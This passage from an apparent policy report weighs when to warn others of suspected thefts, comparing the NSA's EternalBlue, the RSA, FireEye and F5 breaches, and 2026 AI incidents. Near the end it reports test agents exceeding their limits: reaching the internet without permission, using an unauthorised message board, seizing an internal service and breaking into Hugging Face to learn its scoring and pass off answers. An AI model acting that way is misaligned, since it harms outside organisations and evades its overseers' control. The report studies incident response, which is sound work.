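Fixes take time, which is another reason to warn early. If Microsoft needed 60 days to write and test the patch and most customers needed another 60 to install it, the NSA had to warn Microsoft by 15 December 2016, more than three weeks before the sale list appeared, for most customers to have the patch by the April leak. The NSA couldn't have known when the leak would come, but it could have known that waiting until it was nearly certain of the theft might leave too little time for a fix.

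### Why warning one company was enough

Microsoft could write a single fix and send it automatically to computers around the world, so customers with automatic updates switched on did not need to know there was a threat. The limited notice in the example incident goes to 40 vendors and operators, each of which has to do its own search.

The NSA's warning also saved Microsoft a great deal of searching, because the agency could tell it exactly where to look. In January, according to CyberScoop's *Shadow Brokers’ latest leak could have come from beyond NSA staging servers*, Microsoft already knew about the sale list and was investigating. Williams thought that until the files were public, Microsoft could do little beyond studying crash reports for SMB and two other Windows services.

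Microsoft could act on the NSA's warning without believing that a theft had happened. Its engineers could find the flaw in their own code, and fixing it was worthwhile even if the Shadow Brokers were bluffing. Warning too early therefore did not put the NSA's credibility at risk, the way it might for a tornado forecaster or an AI developer.

### Computers without the fix

Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017) describes a flaw that could let an attacker run code on a computer by sending it specially crafted SMBv1 messages. Two days after Microsoft released the patch, the NSA published two advisories. One described immediate installation of all the March patches as critical for defence and other national security networks. The other recommended removing SMBv1 where possible. This was good advice, but the published summaries gave reasons such as three flaws that were already public and SMBv1's outdated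 security, and neither mentioned a stolen exploit. Goodin reports that the officials who warned Microsoft failed to convey to the outside world how serious the flaw was.

The patch also made the April leak seem less serious. Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) said that updates had already dealt with nine of the 12 exploits, including EternalBlue, and that the other three did not work on supported systems. The next day, Fortune (2017) called the release a dud. Yet within weeks, attackers had installed DoublePulsar, another leaked NSA tool, on more than 200,000 Windows computers.

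WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself between unpatched computers, began 59 days after the patch and 28 days after the leak. It infected more than 300,000 computers, and estimates of the losses run as high as $4 billion. Britain's National Health Service had to divert ambulances and cancel over 19,000 appointments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, cites these National Audit Office findings about the health service in Technology Record's *President and chief legal officer discusses cybersecurity and the WannaCry attack*.

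NotPetya followed 105 days after the patch. FedEx estimated its losses at a European subsidiary to be $300 million, and the attack wiped the data of tens of thousands of employees at the food company Mondelez. NotPetya also stole login credentials to spread, so it could reach patched computers on a network where one machine was still vulnerable.

A franker public notice in March might have persuaded more organisations to install the patch sooner, but it would not have protected everyone. Many had still not installed it four weeks after the exploit became public. Some were running old versions of Windows for which Microsoft released the fix only after WannaCry had begun. Nobody knows how many computers the March patch protected, but without it every supported version of Windows would have been open to attack on 14 April.

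### Whether the NSA should have warned sooner

Microsoft thought the NSA should never have kept the flaw secret. In Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), published two days after the WannaCry attack began, Smith compared the loss to the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen". He wanted governments to report flaws to vendors rather than stockpile, sell or exploit them. He also acknowledged that Microsoft had the first responsibility for security, and said that customers had to install updates.

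Some NSA staff had wanted to tell Microsoft about the tool because it was so potent, according to SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry*, which draws on the Post's report. Unnamed officials defended keeping it, saying it was necessary for foreign intelligence.

The NSA's former deputy director wrote the fullest defence signed by a named official. In *No, the U.S. Government Should Not Disclose All Vulnerabilities in Its Possession*, Ledgett (2017) argued that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament", because other countries would keep their own exploits. He wrote that the NSA had historically disclosed more than 90% of the flaws it found. He thought the attackers would have used other flaws if they had not had the NSA's lost exploits. He blamed the criminals who built and released the ransomware, though he thought flawed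 software and customers' failure to update it had contributed to the damage.

His argument that spies need some secret flaws is reasonable, but it doesn't settle what to do when one may have been stolen. The 90% figure doesn't settle that either, since the agency kept the most valuable flaws. And if attackers could easily have found an equally good substitute for EternalBlue, the NSA presumably could have too, so it would have lost little by giving EternalBlue up. Emptywheel adds that most critics wanted a more open process for deciding which flaws to disclose, not the disclosure of every flaw. It also disputes Ledgett's emphasis on the obsolete Windows XP, because WannaCry reportedly hit mainly Windows 7, which already had a fix.

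The case for warning Microsoft was overwhelming by 12 January 2017, and probably good in August 2016, unless the NSA had strong private evidence that the thief had only firewall tools. A patch in autumn 2016 would have given organisations several more months to install it before the leak. Some would still have been exposed, since attackers in Sophos' cases often exploited flaws many months after the vendor's advisory or fix. But if the NSA did warn Microsoft in August, much of the delay came from writing the patch, and the criticism of the agency's timing is unfair.

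### How stolen weights differ

An AI developer would lose less than the NSA by sending a warning. Its model keeps working after vendors hear about the theft, so a false alarm would not destroy it. This is a reason for a lower threshold for warning than the NSA's. But a vendor has to rely much more on the developer's word, because it cannot verify a suspected theft of weights by examining its own code, as Microsoft could verify the SMB flaw.

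The developer should also expect to learn less from the thief than the NSA did. The Shadow Brokers advertised what they had and published samples, apparently to attract buyers. A thief who wants to use a stolen model quietly has no reason to do either, so a developer that waits for evidence as clear as the January list may never warn anyone.

The biggest difference is that a warning about a stolen model can achieve less. EternalBlue depended on a particular flaw, and installing the MS17-010 patch protected a computer from it. Defenders can also scan for known tools, as they could after hackers stole some from the security company FireEye in 2020. A stolen model that finds software flaws does not depend on any one of them, and its attacks can differ each time. After a warning, vendors could find and fix some flaws before the thief does, but the thief could then use the model to look for more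 in the repaired software.

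## Three security suppliers that warned customers: RSA, FireEye and F5

The NSA could warn a single company in private, but a supplier with thousands of customers can't keep its warning quiet for long, and each customer has to decide how to respond. RSA, FireEye and F5 all sell security products or services, and intruders stole something from each that could help attack other organisations. RSA warned its customers in March 2011, FireEye in December 2020 and F5 in October 2025.

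### What each company did not know

A company in this position may not know whether material left its systems, what the material was, or whether anyone will use it. The table shows what each supplier had said about these questions by the day of its announcement, with day 4 of the example incident for comparison.

| Case | Did material leave? | What was it? | Will anyone use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
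| RSA, 17 March 2011 | Yes | Information about its SecurID login products, not specified | Unknown |
| FireEye, 8 December 2020 | Yes | Its tools for testing clients' defences | Unknown, no use seen |
| F5, 15 October 2025 | Yes | Parts of its source code, details of unfixed flaws and some customers' settings | Unknown, no use seen |
| Example, day 4 | 39% likely | The weights of a known model | Unknown |

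RSA, FireEye and F5 each knew that material had been stolen, but had to act without knowing how likely it was to cause harm. They are not direct precedents for a developer that is unsure whether its weights were stolen, but the developer also faces uncertain odds of harm. The expected benefit of a warning depends on the probability that the material was stolen multiplied by the probability that someone uses it. A supplier that is certain of a theft but sees a 14% chance that the thief will use the material has about as much reason to warn as a developer that sees a 14% chance of theft and is certain that a thief would use the weights.

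Checking one more set of records may settle whether the weights were stolen, so a short wait can be worthwhile, but no record inside the company will show what a thief plans to do. A supplier also has less to fear from being wrong about the thief's plans, since few customers would call the warning a false alarm if the theft was real and the thief did nothing.

### RSA's "certain information"

A SecurID token is a small device that displays a login code, which changes about once a minute. The token calculates the code from a secret number, and the customer's server holds the same number to check the code. A thief who had those numbers could calculate the codes too, but to log in, the thief would still need to know which token belonged to which user and would usually need the user's PIN.

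In an open letter on 17 March 2011, RSA told customers that attackers had extracted "certain information", some of it related to SecurID. It did not say whether this included the secret numbers. RSA was "confident" that the information did not allow a successful direct attack on any SecurID customer, but warned that someone could use it to make SecurID less effective "as part of a broader attack". It urged customers to follow the steps in a separate note.

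RSA also emailed customers, according to *RSA Breach Notification* (Mohan, 2011). One reader of that post complained that the company gave no time frame. RSA had written only that it detected the attack "recently", so outsiders could not work out how long it had waited to disclose it. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee that October, RSA's chairman said the company had caught the attack in progress and could therefore disclose it quickly (Coviello, 2011). It had contacted thousands of customers and worked with federal agencies and several industry groups that share warnings.

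On 6 June RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, as Converge Digest's *RSA Comments on SecureID Breach* (2011) reports. Lockheed said it had stopped the attack and lost no data. RSA then offered replacement tokens to customers with concentrated groups of users, typically those protecting intellectual property, according to SecureIDNews' *RSA answers questions regarding security breach* (2011).

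The March wording turned out to be accurate, because the information was later used in a broader attack. But "could potentially be used" could describe either a 2% or a 40% chance of an attack, so it gave customers little help in choosing between cheap precautions and new tokens. If new tokens cost $2 million, a defence contractor that could avert a $100 million loss should buy them at a 2% chance, but a retailer with only $5 million at stake should wait until the chance reaches 40%.

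In *Breach of Trust*, Carr (2011) compared RSA's public letters with its notes to customers and criticised how RSA had handled the questions of what the intruders took, how much they took and who was affected. A supplier may have good reason not to say publicly what was taken, because the thief could learn from it what else he needs. That is a reason to tell the most exposed customers in confidence. RSA could also have offered new tokens to defence contractors in March, when it already thought a broader attack was possible.

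The outcome doesn't show how much the warning helped. Lockheed had more than two months to prepare, but a large defence contractor would have been watching its network closely anyway. In October Coviello still knew of only one attack in which the stolen information had reportedly played a part, but that count would not include successful attacks that nobody had noticed.

According to Sophos, RSA's parent company, EMC, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it did not expect the matter to have a material impact. "Material" here means important to investors. A theft that matters little to the supplier's shareholders can still be serious for a customer whose secrets the supplier's product protects.

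### FireEye's 300 countermeasures

FireEye investigated break-ins for clients and tested their defences by attacking them with its own tools. On 8 December 2020 it announced, in a blog post and an SEC filing published at the same time, that an intruder had stolen some of those tools (copy of the filing in Board Cybersecurity, 2020). Fortune (2020) reported that FireEye had seen no evidence that anyone had used the tools in an attack and did not know whether the thief would use them.

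FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, was more definite about who was responsible, concluding that the attacker was a nation with "top-tier offensive capabilities". He said the attack differed from the tens of thousands of incidents his staff had handled (HSToday quotes the post).

FireEye also published more than 300 countermeasures, including rules that security software can use to recognise the stolen tools. None of the tools relied on flaws unknown to software makers, according to Converge Digest, so organisations could also protect themselves by installing existing updates. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* advised organisations to look for vulnerable software, especially on devices exposed to the internet, and to add a second login check for remote access.

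This made the warning cheap to act on. If installing the rules costs a company $2,000 of staff time and might prevent a $1 million loss, it is worth doing when the chance of preventing that loss is above 0.2%. The company doesn't need to know what the thief intends, and if he never uses the tools, it has lost only the $2,000. A thief can rewrite a tool so that the rules miss it, but he then loses much of the advantage of having stolen a finished one.

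FireEye kept investigating after the announcement. In *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, Mandia (2021) set out to explain to two congressional committees how the company discovered an implant it called SUNBURST. Its investigators traced the intrusion to a server running Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. They took the software apart and found a backdoor the intruders had hidden in an official update. FireEye made this public on 13 December. SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed an affected version, including US government agencies.

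FireEye's second warning mattered far more than its first, because a company that had read only the 8 December announcement could have installed every countermeasure and left the backdoor running. But that was no reason to hold back the first warning, since customers could install the countermeasures without knowing how the thief had got in.

FireEye's shares closed at $15.52 on the day it disclosed the theft and fell as low as $14.00 in later trading, a drop of almost 10%. The warning did not cause all of that drop, because investors would probably have reacted to the theft whenever they learned of it. With a false alarm, more of the loss would come from the notice itself, though the shares might recover once the company withdrew it.

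### F5's 67 days

F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of devices and programs that direct and protect traffic to an organisation's applications. Its customers include 85% of the Fortune 500. An intruder who takes over a BIG-IP device may be able to read the traffic passing through it and move deeper into the network.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Intruders break in, according to unnamed people F5 briefed |
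| 9 August 2025 | F5 learns of the intrusion |
| 12 September 2025 | The Justice Department decides that a delay in public disclosure is warranted |
| 15 October 2025 | F5 announces the theft and releases fixes, and CISA issues an emergency directive |
| 27 March 2026 | CISA warns that attackers are exploiting a flaw F5 fixed in October |
| 22 September 2026 | F5 discloses another flaw that attackers are exploiting |

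The theft included parts of the BIG-IP source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet fixed or disclosed, according to F5's SEC filing, *Form 8-K* (2025). Some of the stolen files also described how a small percentage of customers had set up their systems.

SEC rules normally require a company to report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The Attorney General can allow a delay if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. An F5 spokesperson would not give the reason for F5's delay, according to *Cyber giant F5 Networks says government hackers had ‘long-term’ access*.

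The official delay explains only part of the silence. The Justice Department made its decision 34 days after F5 learned of the intrusion, and F5 announced the theft 33 days later. The SEC's deadline runs from when a company judges an incident to be material, so the company can investigate for weeks before the deadline starts to run. The delay also lets a company postpone its filing for investors, but does not by itself forbid a confidential warning to customers. F5's response team nevertheless told customers and partners on 15 October, the same day as everyone else, according to mnemonic's *Advisory*.

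F5 was asked why it had not disclosed the theft sooner. It replied that it had tried to be timely, responsible, accurate and "actionable", and had worked closely with law enforcement (F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025)). The strongest part of that answer is "actionable", because F5 released fixes on the day of the announcement, as CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2025-037* (2025) confirms. F5 disclosed 45 flaws that quarter, compared with six the quarter before, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. If F5 had described those flaws in August, other attackers could have started using them before customers had any fix.

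F5 expressed doubt mostly by listing what it had no evidence of. It said it had no evidence that anyone had altered its software, or that intruders had reached its customer relations or financial systems. Two outside firms had reviewed the finding about its software, but the filing mentions no outside review of the other finding.

Claims Journal's *Hackers Had Been Lurking in Cyber Firm F5 Systems Since 2023* (2025) gives a reason to be cautious about the second statement. The intruders reportedly did almost nothing for more than a year after breaking in, a tactic for waiting until a company deletes its old logs. A week after the filing, F5 said it had based its view of the unfixed flaws on "available logs". Customers could have judged F5's other statements better if it had told them which months those logs covered.

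### The government's stronger warning

CISA was much blunter. The emergency directive, reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN703* (2025), called the intruder "an imminent threat to federal networks" that use F5 products. CISA explained that someone with the source code could study it for new flaws and build attacks to fit. It ordered civilian agencies to:

- list all their BIG-IP devices and programs
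- check whether anyone could reach the devices' management controls from the internet
- update the main products by 22 October, a week later, and the rest by 31 October
- disconnect internet-facing devices that F5 no longer supported, or explain why they could not.

A senior US official spoke of potentially "catastrophic" compromises, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025). F5 and CISA agreed on the theft and the remedy, and neither reported any misuse. But F5 emphasized that it had seen no attacks, while CISA focused on what an attack could do. A customer who had only F5's statement might reasonably have waited until the next scheduled maintenance to install the updates.

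Other organisations passed on F5's warning. Lockheed Martin, the target in the RSA case, alerted its suppliers the next day in *Mitigate Risk of Compromise on F5 Devices* (2025). WaterISAC told water utilities in *CISA Releases Emergency Directive to Mitigate Vulnerabilities in F5 Devices* (2025). By 22 October, F5 had counted 24,000 downloads of the new versions. An AI developer that announced a theft could expect similar help, but only if its notice contained instructions that organisations such as water utilities could follow.

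CISA can issue an emergency directive about a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, so it doesn't need proof. In principle, it could order agencies to take precautions when model weights had probably been stolen, if the threat to the agencies' systems was substantial. It would first have to learn of the suspected theft and know which precautions to order.

### Later attacks on F5 customers

One of the flaws F5 published on 15 October 2025 looked like a way to crash a BIG-IP system. In March 2026, F5 learned that attackers could use it to run their own code without logging in. NCSC New Zealand's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026) notes that F5 raised the flaw's severity score from 7.5 to 9.8 out of 10. Attackers were already exploiting the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) adds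 that the October fix worked, but that F5 did not say when the attacks had begun.

In October, F5 had written that it knew of no undisclosed flaws that were critical or let attackers run code remotely. That was presumably true, but it depended on F5's understanding of its own flaws, and F5 had misjudged one. A developer could similarly know which weights were stolen but underestimate what a thief could do with them, for example after training the model further.

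It is uncertain whether the attacks resulted from the theft. Beazley Security's *Critical Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation in F5 BIG-IP APM (CVE-2025-53521)* concludes that attackers appear to have used the stolen data, but offers no proof. The timing is consistent with this, but anyone could have built the attack by comparing the fixed software with the older version to see what F5 had changed, which is a common method.

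Evidence from the malware is also ambiguous. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers deploy Linux rootkit on F5 BIG-IP APM devices*, describes a Sophos analysis of a program that hides in memory inside BIG-IP's own web pages and has an installer that can survive upgrades. F5 has linked related activity to the re-rated flaw. Whoever wrote the program knew the product well, as someone with the source code would, but a determined attacker could also learn a lot by buying a device and studying it.

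The flaw disclosed in September 2026 is even harder to connect to the theft of F5's source code. Neither F5 nor CISA named the attackers, according to The Hacker News' *F5 Patches Critical BIG-IP APM Zero-Day Exploited for Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). But the flaw affects two of the versions that F5 had told customers to install in October 2025. Customers who had promptly followed that advice had to update again if they used the affected login feature. Stolen source code can keep leading attackers to new flaws, and so could a stolen model.

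F5's warning was worth acting on even if nobody used the stolen files, because customers who updated quickly fixed a flaw that turned out to be critical. Customers who relied on the original severity score had less reason to hurry. *Attackers Exploit RCE Flaw as 14,000 F5 BIG-IP APM Instances Remain Exposed* (Paganini, 2026) reports that more than 14,000 F5 access systems were still reachable from the internet in April 2026, though that figure doesn't show how many lacked the fix.

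### Whether an early notice tips off the intruder

A company that warns people early could realistically also warn the thief. Coviello told Congress that intruders working for governments set up backup ways in, watch how their victims respond, and adapt.

But an intruder who watches that closely will often detect the response before any warning goes out. In the example, the developer cancels the stolen credential on day 1, and the thief finds out when he next tries to use it. The case for silence is strongest before containment, while investigators are still mapping the intruder's other ways in. F5 said it had seen no new unauthorised activity since it began containing the intrusion, so by October an announcement would have revealed little to the intruders about whether F5 had found them.

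FireEye took a larger risk. By publishing its detection rules, it showed the thief exactly what defenders would look for. It also announced the theft five days before it exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, which gave the intruders time to cover their tracks at other victims. Still, the rules could only protect people who had them, and keeping them from the thief would have meant delaying that protection.

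The developer can compare the two risks with the same arithmetic it uses for other delays. Let a be the probability that a notice alerts the thief, V the value of keeping him unaware while investigators trace the copy, and k the benefit lost per day of delay. If the theft is real, warning at once loses aV on average, and waiting d days loses kd. Both losses arise only if the theft is real, so its probability cancels out. Leaving aside any saving from avoiding a false alarm, silence is worthwhile only if:

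d < aV/k

In the example, the government report is worth $100 million if the theft is real. Suppose all of that value comes from tracing the copy while the thief suspects nothing. If a limited notice to 40 organisations has a 20% chance of reaching him, the expected loss is $20 million. If the notice's benefit falls by $10 million for each day of delay, that loss justifies waiting up to two days. A public notice is certain to reach him, so it would lose the full $100 million, which justifies waiting up to ten days if its benefit falls at the same rate. If cancelling the credential has already halved the value of secrecy, the limits are one day for the limited notice and five for the public one.

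The risk of alerting the thief is therefore a much better argument against early public notice than against confidential notice. It justifies a delay only long enough for a specific operation, such as seizing the server that received the files. On these figures, 67 days would be far too long. F5 had a separate and better reason to wait, because it needed to finish its fixes, but the public cannot judge the official delay without knowing what the Justice Department wanted to protect.

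Some advice can go out without mentioning a theft. In its October directive, CISA told agencies to take BIG-IP management controls off the public internet by following an older, general order on such controls. CISA could have reminded everyone of that order in August without naming F5, much as the government had advised people to restrict Windows file sharing in January 2017. A general reminder would have prompted fewer organisations to act than news of a theft, but it would have revealed almost nothing to the intruder.

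### Countermeasures for a stolen model

Because a stolen model's attacks can differ each time, a developer can't send vendors detection rules like FireEye's, but it could still send other things that would help them.

| What the developer could send | Who could use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that the original model finds in a vendor's software | Software vendors | The thief may find different flaws |
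| Supervised access to the original model | Software vendors | The vendor needs staff to run searches and check the results |
| Digital fingerprints of the weight files | Cloud and hosting companies | Re-saving the files in another format changes the fingerprints |
| Test questions to which the model gives distinctive answers | Agencies that find a suspicious model | Further training may change the answers |
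| Dangerous genetic sequences from the model's safety tests | DNA synthesis firms | The list could help an attacker if it leaked |

The software flaws that the model can find are the closest match to FireEye's countermeasures. The developer still has the model and probably far more computing power than the thief, so it can search the most widely used software first. Its search would only partly overlap with the thief's, because a model's results vary and the thief can choose obscure targets. But, as with EternalBlue, a vendor can check and fix each reported flaw without believing that the weights were stolen.

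Sending findings with a warning also lowers the threshold for sending it. In the example, most of the limited notice's $20 million cost comes from recipients doing their own searching and monitoring. Suppose instead that the developer spends $4 million on the search and each of the 40 recipients spends $100,000 checking and fixing what the developer found. With the same $4 million for lost credibility and leaks, the total is $12 million. If faster fixes raise the benefit from $200 million to $300 million, the threshold falls from 10% to 4%, and the notice is worth sending on day 1.

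That works only if the findings are ready. If the developer starts the search after the intrusion and delays the notice ten days to finish it, it loses $100 million of the benefit if the theft is real. It should either send the warning first and the findings later, or run the search before any intrusion happens. If it searches in advance, it should report each flaw to the vendor as soon as it finds it, because intruders can steal a private stockpile of unfixed flaws, as they did from F5.

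## Two AI incidents of 2026: Claude Mythos and Hugging Face

RSA, FireEye and F5 knew that someone had stolen something, but AI companies have had to make public statements when they knew less. In April 2026, a news report revealed that outsiders were using Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In both cases, companies had to tell people about an intrusion before they had finished investigating it, though neither is a known theft of model weights.

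### Outsiders using a restricted model

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In tests the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so Anthropic did not release it to the public. Instead, the company gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that defenders could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

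Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg cited documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

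The demonstration was strong evidence that the group could use the model, but it couldn't show what they had done with it in the previous two weeks. Bloomberg's source said they had not used it for cybersecurity. TechYes (2026) adds that they reportedly avoided doing so to keep Anthropic from noticing them.

Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorised access" through a vendor's environment, the systems an outside contractor uses to work with the model. It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment.

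Bloomberg was the first to raise the matter publicly. Gizmodo notes that Anthropic confirmed receiving a report, but the statement doesn't make clear whether this was Bloomberg's inquiry or an earlier tip. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the group still had access when Bloomberg published. Anthropic would presumably have cut them off if it had known sooner, so it probably learned of the access from someone else. In late May, *Anthropic investigation opened after Mythos accessed by Discord group* (Harris, 2026) still described the investigation as open. Anthropic does not appear to have published any findings since.

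### Using a model without having its weights

People who use a model through a contractor's account send requests to computers they don't control, so the developer or its partner can record the requests, filter the answers and close the account, which they can't do with a stolen copy.

Closing the account leaves the users with whatever they have already learned. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. An attacker who found even a few such flaws in two weeks could exploit them long after losing access.

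Users can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, or training another model on its answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes a US government warning that six Chinese companies had done this to leading American models. The companies could do it without the weights, but they needed far more answers than a few forum members would be likely to collect in two weeks.

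A warning about temporary access therefore usually averts less harm than a warning about stolen weights. If a few people's temporary access could do only a tenth as much preventable damage as the theft in the example incident, the limited notice would avert $20 million of harm. The notice costs at least that much, so it would not be worth sending even if the access were certain to have happened. A short message to the organisations already searching their code with Mythos would cost much less and could still be worthwhile.

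### What Anthropic's "no evidence" covered

Anthropic's statement was somewhat reassuring about the weights. If the outsiders never got beyond the contractor's environment, they probably never reached the systems where Anthropic stores the weights.

The statement was of very little use to a software vendor worried about attacks, because the danger came from people using the model inside the environment it left out. A vendor could not tell from the statement whether anyone had asked Mythos to search the vendor's code, or whether other people had gained access the same way.

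Some retellings also left out the statement's limits. Futurism made the much broader claim that Anthropic had found no evidence of any unauthorised access to Mythos. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, instead told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum had got in, "it's already been breached by China". The forum's success was evidence of weak controls, which is a reason to think a government breach more likely but falls well short of proving one.

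Anthropic could have prevented some of this confusion by describing its search. It could have said what share of the environment's requests it had records of, how many it had reviewed, whether any concerned software flaws, and when it would next report. If it had no such records, vendors needed to know that too.

How much a developer can conclude from finding nothing depends heavily on how good its search was. Suppose it initially puts the chance that an intruder got further than the known break-in at 10%. If its search would detect four-fifths of such cases, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 2%. If the search would detect only a fifth, the probability is still about 8%. The developer could truthfully say "no evidence" in both cases, yet both probabilities are above the example's 0.5% threshold for a government report.

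OpenAI gave its users more usable information in another incident earlier that year, an attack through the TanStack programming tools. According to Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices*, the company named the affected systems, acknowledged that attackers had taken a limited set of credentials, and said it had found no evidence of a wider breach. It also told users to update its Mac applications by 12 June, which they could do without judging how good the investigation was.

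### Who knew what in the Hugging Face incident

The models that broke into Hugging Face were running as agents, which can carry out many steps without a person approving each one. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
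|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to a hacking test and advise that it need not stop | |
| 5–6 July | Finds that agents have taken over an internal software service, rebuilds it, and tells its maker about a flaw | |
| 11–13 July | Does not know that its agents are inside Hugging Face | Detects the intrusion and cuts off access |
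| 16 July | | Announces the breach without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 17 July | Asks, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data | |
| 19 July | Receives another alert and starts stopping the tests, but sees no link to Hugging Face | |
| 20 July | Contacts Hugging Face about credentials it has found, and discovers the link | Replies that it has already replaced two of them |
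| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | |

The discovery on 20 July was partly luck. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI was asking for help revoking the credentials when it learned that the Hugging Face attacker had used them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had evidence the other needed, and one private message was enough to connect them.

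METR, which evaluates frontier models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI limited the scope to 7 to 13 July, which excludes both the early warnings and the days when OpenAI worked out what had happened and told Hugging Face. beSpacific's repost of METR's text under the same title (2026) says that the investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did, but the account of who at OpenAI knew what comes mostly from OpenAI.

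### Where the nine days went

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, counts from the start of the intrusion on 11 July. By OpenAI's dates, the gap was nine days, and OpenAI didn't know of the link for nearly all of that time. It told Hugging Face on the day it found the link, so a law requiring notice within 72 hours of a reasonable belief would not have made it act faster.

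An earlier trigger for reporting might have helped. On 5 July responders knew that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. A rule like the EU's NIS2 directive, which covers incidents capable of causing serious harm, could have required a first report to the government by 6 July, five days before the agents entered Hugging Face. The agency receiving the report could not have known which company to warn, but it could have asked whether the agents had reached the internet.

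At least one OpenAI team already knew in late May that they had. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July incident did not know that the message board existed. A rule like HIPAA's, which treats an organisation as knowing what its employees know, would give AI developers a strong reason to pass such observations on.

OpenAI also had an opportunity to check for a connection on 17 July. It had recently dealt with its own agents attacking an internal service, and Hugging Face had just described an attack by agents that seemed to run on a security-research tool. Suppose OpenAI had seen only a 2% chance that the two were connected, and comparing server names with Hugging Face would have cost $5,000 of staff time. The comparison was worth doing if a match would have saved more than $250,000. A match might have led OpenAI to stop the tests two days sooner, before the agents gained administrator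 access to one of its research clusters.

A limited notice about a suspected weight theft could also help the developer investigate, because a recipient might recognise an account or server address that the developer does not. The cost-loss calculation for the example leaves out this benefit, so it slightly understates the case for warning early.

### Whether any weights left

Data certainly left Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says that agents downloaded four private code repositories, obtained credentials for Hugging Face's systems, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says that Hugging Face identified five customer datasets the agents had reached.

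Neither company has reported that model weights left its systems. When Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" in its first notice, it was referring to changes to public files, which anyone can already download, not to copying of private ones. In the same notice, it said more firmly that its software packages were "verified clean". Dubach similarly points out that although Hugging Face later found no bulk extraction from its databases in the logs it reviewed, this does not prove that nothing left.

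OpenAI said that the incident had not affected its customer data or the functions and availability of its products, but that statement did not mention weights. By 23 July it had locked down the weights of the family of research models involved, and it later moved them to restricted storage. These steps were precautions, not evidence of theft. But on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family that was still running. A company cannot confidently rule out the theft of its weights until it has located every copy.

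### How the accounts changed

In its 21 July statement, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and said it was sharing them to help defenders understand what had happened and what models could now do. But it stated some of them too firmly. For example, it said the models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's "production database". SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed the incident and found that the models had failed to reach the main database but had got into a smaller internal one.

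OpenAI wrote that "all evidence" suggested the models were fixated on finding a solution to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could pass the answers off as legitimate, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

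On 28 July OpenAI added that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the services' owners directly. It also said that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

Hugging Face revised its account too. In its first technical reconstruction, it had confused the length of the whole campaign, about four and a half days, with the two and a half days the agents spent inside its systems. It also stopped describing the stolen datasets as test answers and said only that they appeared to be connected. Dubach argues that such changes are a failure only if they are made silently. That seems right, because nobody could have published these details accurately on 16 July, and customers needed to hear about the breach that week.

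### Comparing the three companies

| Question | Anthropic | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted the public statement? | A press report | Its own detection of an intruder | A link to a breach already made public |
| How did it express doubt? | Investigation under way, no evidence of wider effects | Assessment unfinished, model unknown | Findings preliminary |
| Whom did it say it was telling privately? | Nobody mentioned | Police, and any affected customers or partners | Hugging Face, the maker of the flawed software, and the owners of other affected services |
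| Did updates follow? | No published findings | Technical account in late July, then corrections | Updates on 28 and 29 July, a talk on 5 August, full report on 26 August |

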